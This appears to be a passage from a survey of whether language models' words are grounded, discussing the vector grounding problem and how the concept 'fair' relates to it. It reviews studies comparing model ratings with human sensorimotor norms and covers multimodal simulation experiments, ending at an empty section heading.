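"Fair" falls somewhere between "and" and "horse". It doesn't name an object, and much of what people know about fairness is how it relates to other concepts. Someone who gets less than a fair share has grounds for complaint, similar cases call for similar treatment, and being unlucky is different from being wronged. A person who knew all this would know most of what "fair" means, whatever they had seen or felt. So the relational view gives the body no special role, and bodily metaphors matter for the relations they carry over,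 as in Gentner's account.

General relations between words can still leave a word's application open. Two hospitals may agree that a fair rota gives everyone an equal share, though one counts shifts and the other counts hours. A defender of the relational view can reply that the link between fairness and hours is one more relation to learn, but then much depends on how closely the model's relations match ours in detail. A model that matched people only at the general level could explain fairness correctly and still misjudge whether a particular rota is fair.

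### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A language model turns each token into a vector, and training gives words with similar uses similar vectors. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the symbols Harnad wrote about, but they still seem to relate only to other vectors. The vector grounding problem is whether these vectors can be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them.

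Part of the confusion, they argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things, some of them within language.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | An example with "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and what it is about | Rotas, prices and trials that really are fair |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The sight of equal slices, the feel of balance |
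| Relational | A word and other words | "Just", "equal", "cheating" |
| Communicative | Different speakers' uses of a word | Two nurses agreeing to count hours, not shifts |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A database of employment rules |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four connect representations to more representations, which leaves open how any of them comes to be about the world. A mental image of a dog, for example, still needs something that makes it an image of a dog.

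This is too quick as an objection to Harnad, because he addressed the point. He held that sensory representations are causally connected to objects and have a history of interaction with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a causal connection and a history. The main difference is that they allow the causal chain to pass through other people's writing.

Their first requirement is that an internal state carries information about something and that the system uses that information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a person can use it to find the fire. But unlike a representation, smoke can't be wrong. So they also require that the state has the function of carrying the information, and they take functions to come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive. In the same way, some brain cells have the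 function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion activates them and there is no edge, they misrepresent.

Text can meet the first requirement indirectly, because models train on what people write about things they have observed. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it because others have told them about it. They also learn what "democracy" means from other people and social practice rather than from contact with an object. People probably learn "fair" more the way they learn "democracy" than the way they learn "horse", though children also see food divided unequally.

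### What human feedback is supposed to add

The second requirement is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback. In a simplified case, the judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Internal states that carry information about the world help the model produce true answers, so training selects them for that reason, and they acquire the function of carrying that information. The model can still make mistakes, as long as success depends on how the world is and not just on which words usually come next.

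Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that, in narrow domains, learning to predict text may be enough for a model's words to have meaning. Researchers trained one model only on transcripts of games of Othello, a board game, and found that its internal states encoded whether each square was empty and, if not, whose piece it held. When they altered the state for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that training on ordinary text generally has the same effect.

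On their account, reference doesn't require images or a body if feedback on text is enough. Images and a body don't guarantee reference either, because it depends on what training selects for. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so its training gives its states no clear function beyond matching. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Its developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words refer to.

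In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training does select internal states that help actions succeed. They think this kind of training can add to a model's grounding. Experiments would still need to test whether such models also come closer to human judgment.

Feedback about what is "fair" is harder to check than feedback about plain facts. If a judge accepts that Paris is in Germany, anyone can find the mistake with an atlas, but judges comparing two verdicts on the Christmas rota have only their own moral opinions and each other's arguments. If there are facts about fairness and the judges are good at recognising them, training may select states that track fairness. Otherwise it may select states that track the judges' approval, and the model's word "unfair" would then be about approval. In either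 case, the model's verdicts should resemble the judges', including any mistakes they share.

A body would help with only part of this problem. When a robot hands out cups unfairly, nothing goes physically wrong, as it would if the robot dropped one. The evidence of failure comes from people who object, and a model trained only on text can learn about such objections.

### Objections and referential profiles

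The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that human feedback is a relatively marginal step in training, and that because models are already impressive without it, it would be odd if this step determined whether their words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are different things, since many simple organisms have internal states that are about their surroundings, while a complex system might have none.

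Readers of the Brains Blog post raised a broader objection. One argued that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature, and more complicated causal connections wouldn't change that. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they claim only that some of a model's states and outputs are about things in the world, not that the model understands language or has a mind. But this makes their conclusion weaker than it first appears, since Bender and Koller could grant that a model has states about coconuts and still deny that it intends to tell anyone anything.

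Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise another difficulty in the post. Because models have such an unusual history, their states might be about features of the world that don't match any human concept. For "fair", a model might track some mixture of equal shares, polite wording and likely approval, which would match fairness in most ordinary cases but differ from it in others.

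The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that the usual picture of reference, which philosophers often describe as a word "hooking onto" a thing, is too simple even for people. Nobody can inspect that link in another person's head. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can say which country it is the capital of, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. People's profiles also draw on perception, memory and emotion. A model has none of these, but Rhee argues that it can inherit part of a profile from the traces of human practice in text.

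Rhee explains how training could produce such profiles. If the model gives a token *v* probability *p*(*v*), the gradient for that token's score is *p*(*v*) − 1 if the token came next and *p*(*v*) if it didn't. Each correction therefore raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others, especially those to which the model had given high probability. Over many contexts, this separates the uses of a word. The tokens that tend to follow "Paris" in a passage about museums differ from those that follow it in a passage about Texas.

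As evidence that models have such structures, Rhee cites a pattern of activity that the AI company Anthropic found inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern is associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model's output turned towards the bridge. This shows that the pattern helps to produce text about the bridge. Sceptics dispute whether the pattern is about the bridge itself or only about the way people write about it, and the experiment doesn't settle that question.

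Profiles suit "fair" better than hooks do, because no single object corresponds to the word. A competent speaker knows that a fair coin has equal chances, that a fair trial needs an impartial judge, and that fair hair has nothing to do with either. Being cheated would enrich a person's profile, but Rhee doesn't treat that experience as necessary for using the word. Rhee suggests that many of a model's errors come from activating the wrong profile. If the hospital drew lots every year and the same nurse kept losing, a model that applied only the standard for coins would classify the result as fair, but many people would want to make some allowance for the nurse's bad luck.

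### Meaning a word and applying it well

A manager who sincerely thinks it fair to pay women less than men for the same work means fairness by "fair" and is wrong about it. If the manager meant something else by the word, the claim might be true. So a speaker has to mean something by a word to be wrong about that thing, and meaning it doesn't make them reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for models too. On their account, a model that often invents facts can still have states that refer to the world.

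Good performance doesn't require meaning either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with identical numbers, one that got them through training and one that got them by chance. On their account, only the trained model refers to anything, because only it has the right history. Yet with the same settings, both would give the same verdict on every rota. In real models, the history that is supposed to supply reference may also improve accuracy, because developers reward accurate answers. But people can check the accuracy without first deciding whether the model refers to anything.

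Harnad drew the same distinction in another footnote. He wrote that if a symbol system performs well enough for an engineer's purposes, there is no reason to demand that its symbols have intrinsic meaning. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. His suspicion and Bender and Koller's claim that a model's use of language will eventually go wrong are both predictions about performance, so testing them requires evidence of what models do.

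Whether or not a model can mean anything by its words, its judgement about the Christmas rota could be one that a thoughtful person would accept, or it could be biased or based on the wrong facts. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would need to test it on disputes unlike those in its training text, and on cases where the people who gave the feedback were likely to be wrong.

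## How much of the senses, movement and space can be learned from text?

A language model that has never lifted anything may still learn from text that pianos are heavy, that people lift with their arms and backs, and that carrying a piano upstairs is miserable. Experiments can measure how much of this a model learns without settling whether the model's words mean anything. This matters because value concepts such as burden and closeness draw on bodily experience.

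Most of the experiments use human norms, which are published ratings of words, averaged over many people. The largest set, the Lancaster norms, covers about 40,000 English words. Its ratings come from 3,500 people, who scored from 0 to 5 how much they experience each concept through six senses and through movements of five parts of the body (hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, head, and torso). The six senses are the familiar five plus interoception, the sense of what goes on inside the body, such as hunger or a racing heart.

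### Why text contains traces of the body

People write about what they see, feel and do, so words for similar experiences tend to appear in similar sentences. "Lemon" and "vinegar" both appear near "sour" and "sharp", so a program that only counts neighbouring words can detect a similarity between them. A technique older and simpler than language models uses this pattern to give each word one fixed vector, calculated from the words that appear near it.

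Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used word vectors to measure how much sensory information text contains. They had native speakers rate 3,000 Mandarin words on the 11 Lancaster scales. For 2,859 of those words, they found ready-made vectors that the Chinese company Tencent had trained on web pages and news. They then fitted a ridge regression for each scale, which predicts a word's rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector:

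predicted rating = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the vector. The fitting procedure sets *b* and the weights *w* to match the human ratings as closely as possible while keeping the weights small. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on nine tenths of the words, predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every word.

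The predicted ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, where 1 means that two lists put the words in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was lowest for taste (0.39) and highest for vision (0.78). For example, people rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste, and the regression predicted 3.0. People rated "longing" 4.15 for interoception, and the regression predicted 3.6. As a rough yardstick, the human ratings also correlated at 0.62 on average with an earlier set of Chinese ratings, though that comparison covered fewer words and only nouns.

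Tencent's vectors reflect only patterns of words, so this is unusually clear evidence that text alone contains sensory information. But the regression needed thousands of human ratings to extract that information. A model trained only to predict text isn't given such ratings, and it could contain the information without using it to answer questions.

Results for English are similar. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted Lancaster ratings for English words and phrases and did better on all 11 scales than a baseline that always guesses the average rating. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell, the two senses on which the Chinese regression did worst. These results are compatible because how well text seems to convey a sense depends partly on the measure. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so a prediction near zero is nearly right for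 both "Tuesday" and "justice", and the average error stays small. A rank correlation depends instead on putting words in the right order, which is hard when their ratings hardly differ. Over 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 on taste and smell.

Even a word's spelling can give some information about the senses. For example, "glitter", "gleam" and "glow" all describe light and begin with "gl-". Gupta and colleagues used BERT, an early text-only model, to predict which senses people would connect with invented words such as "crilollering", which it linked to hearing. They then asked 281 students to pick the three words out of seven that best fitted a given sense or body part. The students' choices matched the predictions significantly for 6 of the 11 senses and body parts, most closely for interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body.

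### Comparing patterns of similarity

Two systems' ratings can match on separate scales even when the relations between concepts differ. Vinegar and roses both smell strong, but people don't think of them as alike, partly because they taste only vinegar. Representational similarity analysis tests for this by checking whether the same pairs of items are similar in both systems.

The method treats each word's ratings as coordinates and calculates the distance between every pair of words. With two scales, taste *t* and smell *s*, the distance between words 1 and 2 is √((*t*₁ − *t*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²). The table shows this calculation for three words with invented ratings.

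| | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon (taste, smell) | 5, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Vinegar (taste, smell) | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Rose (taste, smell) | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Distance from lemon to vinegar | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance from vinegar to rose | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Distance from lemon to rose | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The last step is to compute the rank correlation between the person's distances and each model's. Model A uses less of the scale than the person does, but it puts the three pairs in the same order, so the correlation is 1. Model B rates vinegar exactly as the person does but places lemon much closer to rose than to vinegar, and its correlation is −0.5. Real studies use many more words, and 50 words give 1,225 pairs.

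Chen and colleagues compared distances based on their predicted ratings with distances based on human ratings and found a correlation of 0.54. So text preserves a good part of the pattern of distances, in addition to the ratings on single scales.

The method compares only distances, so the two systems need not use the same scales. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) used it to compare text-only models' internal representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which colours that look similar to people lie close together. The two patterns corresponded to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Like the people born blind who knew that two stop signs should match, the models had learned some of the structure of colour without seeing it.

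### What the models of 2023 knew about 4,442 words

Word vectors show what text contains, but not what a language model will report when asked. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate words on the Lancaster scales. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The analysis covered 4,442 words, although PaLM failed to return ratings for many of them.

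The models also rated words on seven scales from the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people had judged about 5,500 words. The scales cover how good or bad something is (valence), how exciting it is, how much control it makes people feel, its size, its association with men or women, how concrete it is and how easy it is to imagine. Xu and colleagues call these scales non-sensorimotor because the questions don't mention any sense or body part, but they accept that the body may still influence the answers.

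The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. But when given the Lancaster questions about their own experience, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each concept. The tasks therefore differed slightly, since people described their own experience and the models estimated other people's.

The models' ratings agreed strongly with human ratings on most of the Glasgow scales and much less on the Lancaster ones. On valence, the correlation with the human averages was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, reports median correlations of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the Glasgow scales, and 0.35 and 0.57 on the Lancaster scales. For movements of the foot or leg, the correlations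 were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

Averages smooth out individual quirks, so the 2025 study also tested, for each model on each scale, whether one run of the model agreed with one person as well as another person did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, there was no sign that the model did worse than a person. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

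GPT-4 achieved all six of those successes on the Lancaster scales. On vision, touch and hand or arm movement, it agreed with individual raters more closely than they agreed with one another. This can happen because people's ratings scatter around the average, so a model near the average will agree fairly well with everyone. The study's title is therefore too sweeping for GPT-4, which recovered several sensory features. But GPT-4 had trained on images, so its success doesn't show that text is enough. Neither text-only model matched individual people on any sense or movement.

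In representational similarity analysis, agreement for the OpenAI models was only slightly lower on the senses than on the Glasgow scales (*d* = −0.13), but far lower on movement (*d* = −1.87). For the Google models, agreement was far lower on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, and did not differ significantly between the senses and movement. A steady decline from goodness and excitement through the senses to movement therefore describes OpenAI's models better than Google's.

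If these ratings are a fair guide, the models' knowledge suited some value concepts better than others. Judging harm depends heavily on how bad things are, which the models rated almost as people do. The concept of burden draws on effort in the arms, back and legs, which the models rated least like people do.

Value words are mostly abstract, so the results would matter less for them if they held only for concrete words like "flower". Xu and colleagues found almost the same pattern after controlling for concreteness. The early version of their paper reported somewhat lower agreement on abstract words. GPT-4's median across all the scales was 0.56 on abstract words and 0.65 on concrete words. On abstract words too, the models did better on the Glasgow scales than on the Lancaster scales.

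### Why movement might be harder

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak results on movement. First, people may seldom describe movement in detail. Someone who writes "she picked up the cup" leaves out the grip, the turn of the wrist and the adjustment for the weight of the tea, because readers can supply them. Second, knowledge of movement may depend on having a body more than knowledge of colour does. They cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas impairs people's understanding of action words.

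The Chinese word vectors are some evidence against both explanations. The regression ranked words more accurately on every movement scale than on taste and smell, so text must contain a fair amount of information about which concepts involve movement. But the Lancaster questions cover only how much a part of the body is involved. Text could contain enough information to predict the answers well and still omit nearly everything about how the movement is performed, which neither study measured.

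Xu and colleagues also point out that text is an inefficient way to learn about the senses. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 20,000 years. Children learn what a flower is like from a tiny fraction of that much language, helped by seeing, touching and smelling real flowers.

The ratings from OpenAI's two models date from May and June 2023, and all four models are now several generations old. The study also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model, which performed about as well as GPT-4.

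### Did training on images help?

GPT-4 agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did, and Xu and colleagues asked whether its training on images was the reason. They argued that images should help most on scales related to seeing, so they used the human ratings to measure how strongly each of the 18 scales correlated with the vision scale. Ease of imagining correlated at 0.69 and concreteness at 0.62, while taste and torso movement hardly correlated at all. They then tested whether these correlations predicted how much agreement improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

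Scales more closely linked to vision improved more, and this link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales (*R*² = 0.70). For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%. As a control in the early version of the study, the researchers replaced vision with other scales as the reference point. The less a reference scale had to do with vision, the weaker the pattern became, and for some scales it vanished or reversed.

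The weakness of the analysis is that the paired models differ in more than their training on images. GPT-4 is also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has published few details of how it trained either. GPT-3.5 also started very low on the most visual scales, at 0.27 for vision and 0.26 for ease of imagining, which left more room for general improvement there than on valence. Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on foot and leg movement also started low and rose much less. But with 18 scales and two pairs of models, the regression is only suggestive evidence that images helped.

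Later evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, compared OpenAI's models on 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. The models included GPT-4o, which handles sound and video as well as text and images. For a human benchmark, the researchers repeatedly split each word's raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages.

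| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o takes more kinds of input than GPT-4, but it matched people much less closely on vision and no more closely on hearing. This is evidence against the idea that more kinds of input bring a model closer to people. Lee and colleagues chose the pair because they believe the two models are of similar size, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

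The benchmark also slightly favors the models, because averages from ten people are noisier than the full human averages the models had to match, and this lowers the figure for people. Even so, GPT-4 came close on every sense. It tended to give higher ratings than people, as did the other models, and to spread them over more senses. For "teatime", GPT-4o rated touch at 2.9, while people rated it at 1.3.

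### A model that gives lemons no taste

Small models can give very inaccurate ratings. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from five developers. Like Xu and colleagues, they found that the models' ratings matched people's better on the Glasgow scales than on the senses. People gave "lemon" 4.45 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's small Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01.

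Gemma probably learned that lemons have a taste, since so much writing mentions how sour they are, but didn't turn that information into a suitable number. The form of the question also seems to matter a great deal. In Lee and colleagues' study, which used the full instructions written for human raters, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached a correlation of 0.33 on vision. When other researchers gave the same version of the model a shorter prompt and a different set of words, the correlation was −0.08.

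Newer models are better at direct ratings. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.76 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.72 across 14 scales. However, models resembled people much less when they had to list a concept's properties unprompted.

### Teaching a model to rate

If a model has the information but can't express it as a rating, a little training on ratings of some words should also improve its ratings of others. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose. They fine-tuned one copy on English ratings of 2,358 words, covering all 11 Lancaster scales, and another on Dutch ratings of the equivalent Dutch words, covering the six senses but not movement.

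The researchers then had both copies rate 1,572 new words and used representational similarity analysis to compare their ratings with human ones. On English words, agreement rose from 0.19 before fine-tuning to 0.72 in the copy trained on English and 0.58 in the copy trained on Dutch. On Dutch words, it rose from 0.13 to 0.72 in the Dutch copy and 0.64 in the English copy. Most of the gain therefore carried over from one language to the other.

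Some of the improvement also carried over to scales outside the training. The Dutch copy was not trained on any movement ratings, yet its agreement with people on the movement scales rose from 0.11 to 0.35. This fits the human ratings, in which some senses and movements go together. In the Chinese ratings, for instance, words that people associate with touch also tend to involve the hands, and words for sounds tend to involve the mouth.

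Gains carried over poorly between tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a third copy on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its agreement on movement rose only to 0.14, and on 5 of the 11 scales it was no better than the original model. Wu and colleagues didn't report whether training on ratings helps a model answer questions. That would be more useful to know, because people rely on models for answers far more often than for ratings.

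The fine-tuning suggests that the original model already had much of the information. After the model was trained on English ratings, its profile for "shouter" peaked at hearing and the mouth, as the human profile does. Training on ratings of other words can't explain those peaks unless the model already had information about what shouting involves. GPT-4o-mini had also been trained on images, so some of this information may have come from pictures, though they are an unlikely source for what shouting sounds like.

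Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations. Their main evidence is that the words the model rated accurately before fine-tuning were not especially likely to be the ones it rated accurately afterwards. If fine-tuning had improved all the ratings equally, the order of the words by accuracy would have stayed roughly the same. But they compared the model's ratings, not its internal states, so fine-tuning could have had the same effect by changing only how the model turns its knowledge into numbers.

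### Balance, direction and distance

Uprightness, balance and closeness draw on spatial knowledge. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) gave language models three psychology experiments on image schemas that researchers had earlier run with people.

One experiment compared language models with 27 students who had rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly 32 phrases with the verb "stand", such as "stand at attention", relate to five schemas, including balance, verticality and resistance. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.63 on average, with the highest correlation for resistance (0.82) and the lowest for balance (0.49). Balance also had the lowest average across all the models. When the phrases used a synonym of "stand", such as "pass the test of time", GPT-4's average was 0.58, so it wasn't relying only on the word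 "stand". A similar experiment on the word "on", with schemas such as support and pressure, gave an average of 0.55.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from rating one phrase at a time, whereas people had rated whole lists and could compare the items. GPT-4 gave "the clock stands on the mantle" 1 out of 7 for balance, while people gave it 4.46. When Wicke and Wachowiak showed GPT-4 that phrase together with "stand in awe", it raised its rating of the clock phrase to 4 and gave "stand in awe" 2.

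The third experiment used answers from 173 students who had matched 30 verbs, such as "lifted" and "offended", to drawings of an arrow pointing up, down, left or right. Wicke and Wachowiak compared the models' choices between vertical and horizontal for each verb with the students' choices. GPT-4's correlation with the students was 0.58 when the options were words and about 0.82 when they were typed arrows. When the version of GPT-4 that accepts images was given the original drawings, the correlation was only about 0.57, and two open models that accept images showed no correlation. The researchers attribute the poor results with drawings to training on natural images, which are very different from abstract line drawings.

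These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the human samples behind the experiments on "stand" and "on" are small. The models' training data may also have included the original papers, although Wicke and Wachowiak doubt that the models could have reproduced the results from them. The correlations are still good evidence that text conveys some information about these schemas, including in abstract phrases.

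*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) was another early study, and it looked for spatial knowledge inside Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. The same kind of regression that Chen and colleagues used could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a model's internal state on reading the place's name. Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so text contains a rough map. But people don't learn where Japan is through their bodies either, so the result is evidence of geographical knowledge, and we learn little from it about near and far as a person experiences them from where they stand.

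"This" and "that" come closer to that experience, since choosing between them depends on what is near or far and from whose point of view. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a test of such words in two languages on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Chinese models, using only written questions. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on the great majority of items. The exception was the simplest case, in which something is near the speaker.

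A statistically significant difference can be small. It can also arise when a model prefers the same answer as most people, if its answers vary less than theirs. Still, these models were among the best available in late 2025, and the result is a reason for caution about closeness. A model could use "close friend" perfectly and still understand the spatial distinction behind it in a less human way.

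### Using what the ratings measure

A rating measures only how strongly people associate a word such as "ladder" with sight or with their legs. Using that knowledge is a different task. For example, if two people are standing on a ladder and one drops a hammer, a model has to use their relative heights to work out who is in danger.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge with 1,400 questions covering vision and four other senses. Nearly all the models did significantly worse on the visual questions than on the others, particularly on those that required spatial reasoning about symbols, geometry or the body. Training text-only models on images gave them no clear advantage over the originals. Yet Chen and colleagues could predict the vision scale from text better than any other. A model can easily learn from text that a triangle is something people see, but it needs more than that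 to work out what a particular shape looks like after someone turns it over.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of knowledge with minimal pairs, which are cases that differ in only one feature. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) describes a test of 4,374 items in which models match a statement to the situation that makes it plausible. The subjects range from helping and hindering to left and right. For example, if a window is directly in front of Maria and she makes a quarter turn to the left, the window is now on her right. If she turns to the right instead, it is on her left. A model that has learned only that "left" and "right" are spatial words can't work out both answers.

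Value metaphors depend more on inferences about physical situations than on the strength of a sensation. Understanding the burden metaphor requires knowing that a load is lighter when two people share it, that a stronger person can carry more, and that everyone eventually tires. People often write about these facts, so a text-only model has a good chance of learning them even if it underrates how much a heavy load involves the torso.

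## Do models that also see or act come closer to people?

The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 could not separate the effect of training on pictures from that of general improvement. To isolate that effect, researchers need to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on pictures.

### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same text for the same time, add pictures to the training of only one, and then test both on the same written questions. Pictures usually come with captions, so the text-only copy should be trained on the captions too. Otherwise, any advantage of the multimodal copy might come from the extra text about what things look like.

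Few published comparisons meet these conditions. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, came close by training small models with and without pictures on datasets of different sizes. Pictures helped the models learn word meanings, but almost exclusively when there was little text.

The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears, comes close in another way. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), entrants in the main text-only track and the multimodal track could use at most 100 million words, and multimodal entrants could add unlimited pictures. The organisers scored both kinds of model on language-only tasks. But half of the multimodal dataset they suggested consists of captioned pictures, so a team that uses it replaces half of its ordinary text with captions,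 and the words its model is trained on cover different subjects from a text-only model's, even when the number of words is the same.

*Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) describes a more tightly controlled experiment on timing. The researchers took copies of a one-billion-parameter model from different points in its text-only training, then trained each one further on a mixture of text and captioned pictures. This isolates the effect of introducing pictures earlier or later, but not the effect of training on pictures at all, because every copy eventually did.

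Most other studies use models that companies have already trained. The most useful comparisons pair a language model with a multimodal model from the same family that shares much of its design, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. But the multimodal model has usually had extra training, which could improve its answers even if the pictures contributed nothing. These comparisons are therefore more informative when the multimodal model does no better, although extra training can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier.

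### An egg in a skillet

Another approach is to give multimodal models the tests that psychologists use to detect mental simulation in people. In one test, people read a sentence like "There was an egg in the skillet", then see a picture of an egg and say whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. The answer is yes whether the egg is whole or cracked open, but people tend to answer faster when its shape matches the one the sentence implies. Many psychologists infer that readers simulate the scene as they read.

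Jones and Trott (2024), in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, adapted the test for four models, three of them versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The models turn a sentence into a vector *S* and each picture into a vector of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well the sentence and picture match. With *W* for the whole egg and *C* for the cracked one, the probability that the model assigns to the whole egg is

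*p* = exp(*S*·*W*) / (exp(*S*·*W*) + exp(*S*·*C*))

A model that infers the implied shape should give a picture of a whole egg a higher probability when the sentence puts the egg in a refrigerator than when it puts the egg in a skillet. Jones and Trott used 60 sets of sentences and pictures for shape, 12 for colour (someone who always or never takes milk in her coffee) and 24 for orientation (a baseball bat held high or swung at a ball).

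Jones, Bergen and Trott extended this work in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024). They preregistered its four studies, recording their plans before collecting the results. The first study also tested implied size and loudness, and found no sensitivity to either.

| Implied feature | Jones and Trott's four models | First preregistered study | People |
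|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Effect in three | Effect | Faster when the picture matches |
| Colour | Effect in two | Effect | Faster when the picture matches, though early studies found the reverse |
| Orientation | Effect in none | No effect | Small effect in some studies, none in the largest |

*Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) found that people responded faster to pictures with matching shape, colour or orientation, with a larger effect for shape than for orientation. *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* (Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence of the colour effect in both groups. But *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (Chen, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found no compelling evidence of an orientation effect among nearly 4,000 people. The models' failure on orientation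 may therefore not distinguish them from people.

When a sentence stated the colour or orientation outright, as in "It was a red traffic light", all four of Jones and Trott's models preferred the right picture, so they could recognise the features they missed when a sentence only implied them. One of the four, ImageBind, also learns from sound, depth, heat and motion sensors, which detect movement somewhat as the inner ear does. It showed the largest effect for shape, but it too was insensitive to implied orientation.

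In their third study, Jones, Bergen and Trott found that the models' matching scores could not fully explain people's responses on the same task. In the fourth, they compared CLIP, which processes the sentence and the picture separately, with ViLT, which processes them together. ViLT predicted people's responses to shape better, although it was trained on far less data. The way a model combines words and pictures may matter more than the number of pictures in its training data.

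These tests have no text-only control, since a text-only model can't take a picture as input. They also weaken the usual interpretation of the human results, which is that people simulate what they read. CLIP learned only from pictures and captions, so the effect for shape can arise from statistical association.

The evidence for simulated movement is weaker still. In a well-known experiment, people responded faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the action in a sentence, for example towards the body after reading about opening a drawer. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues could not reproduce this in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Researchers testing whether a robot's model simulates movement as people do would therefore have no reliable human effect to compare it with.

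### Concrete words and abstract words

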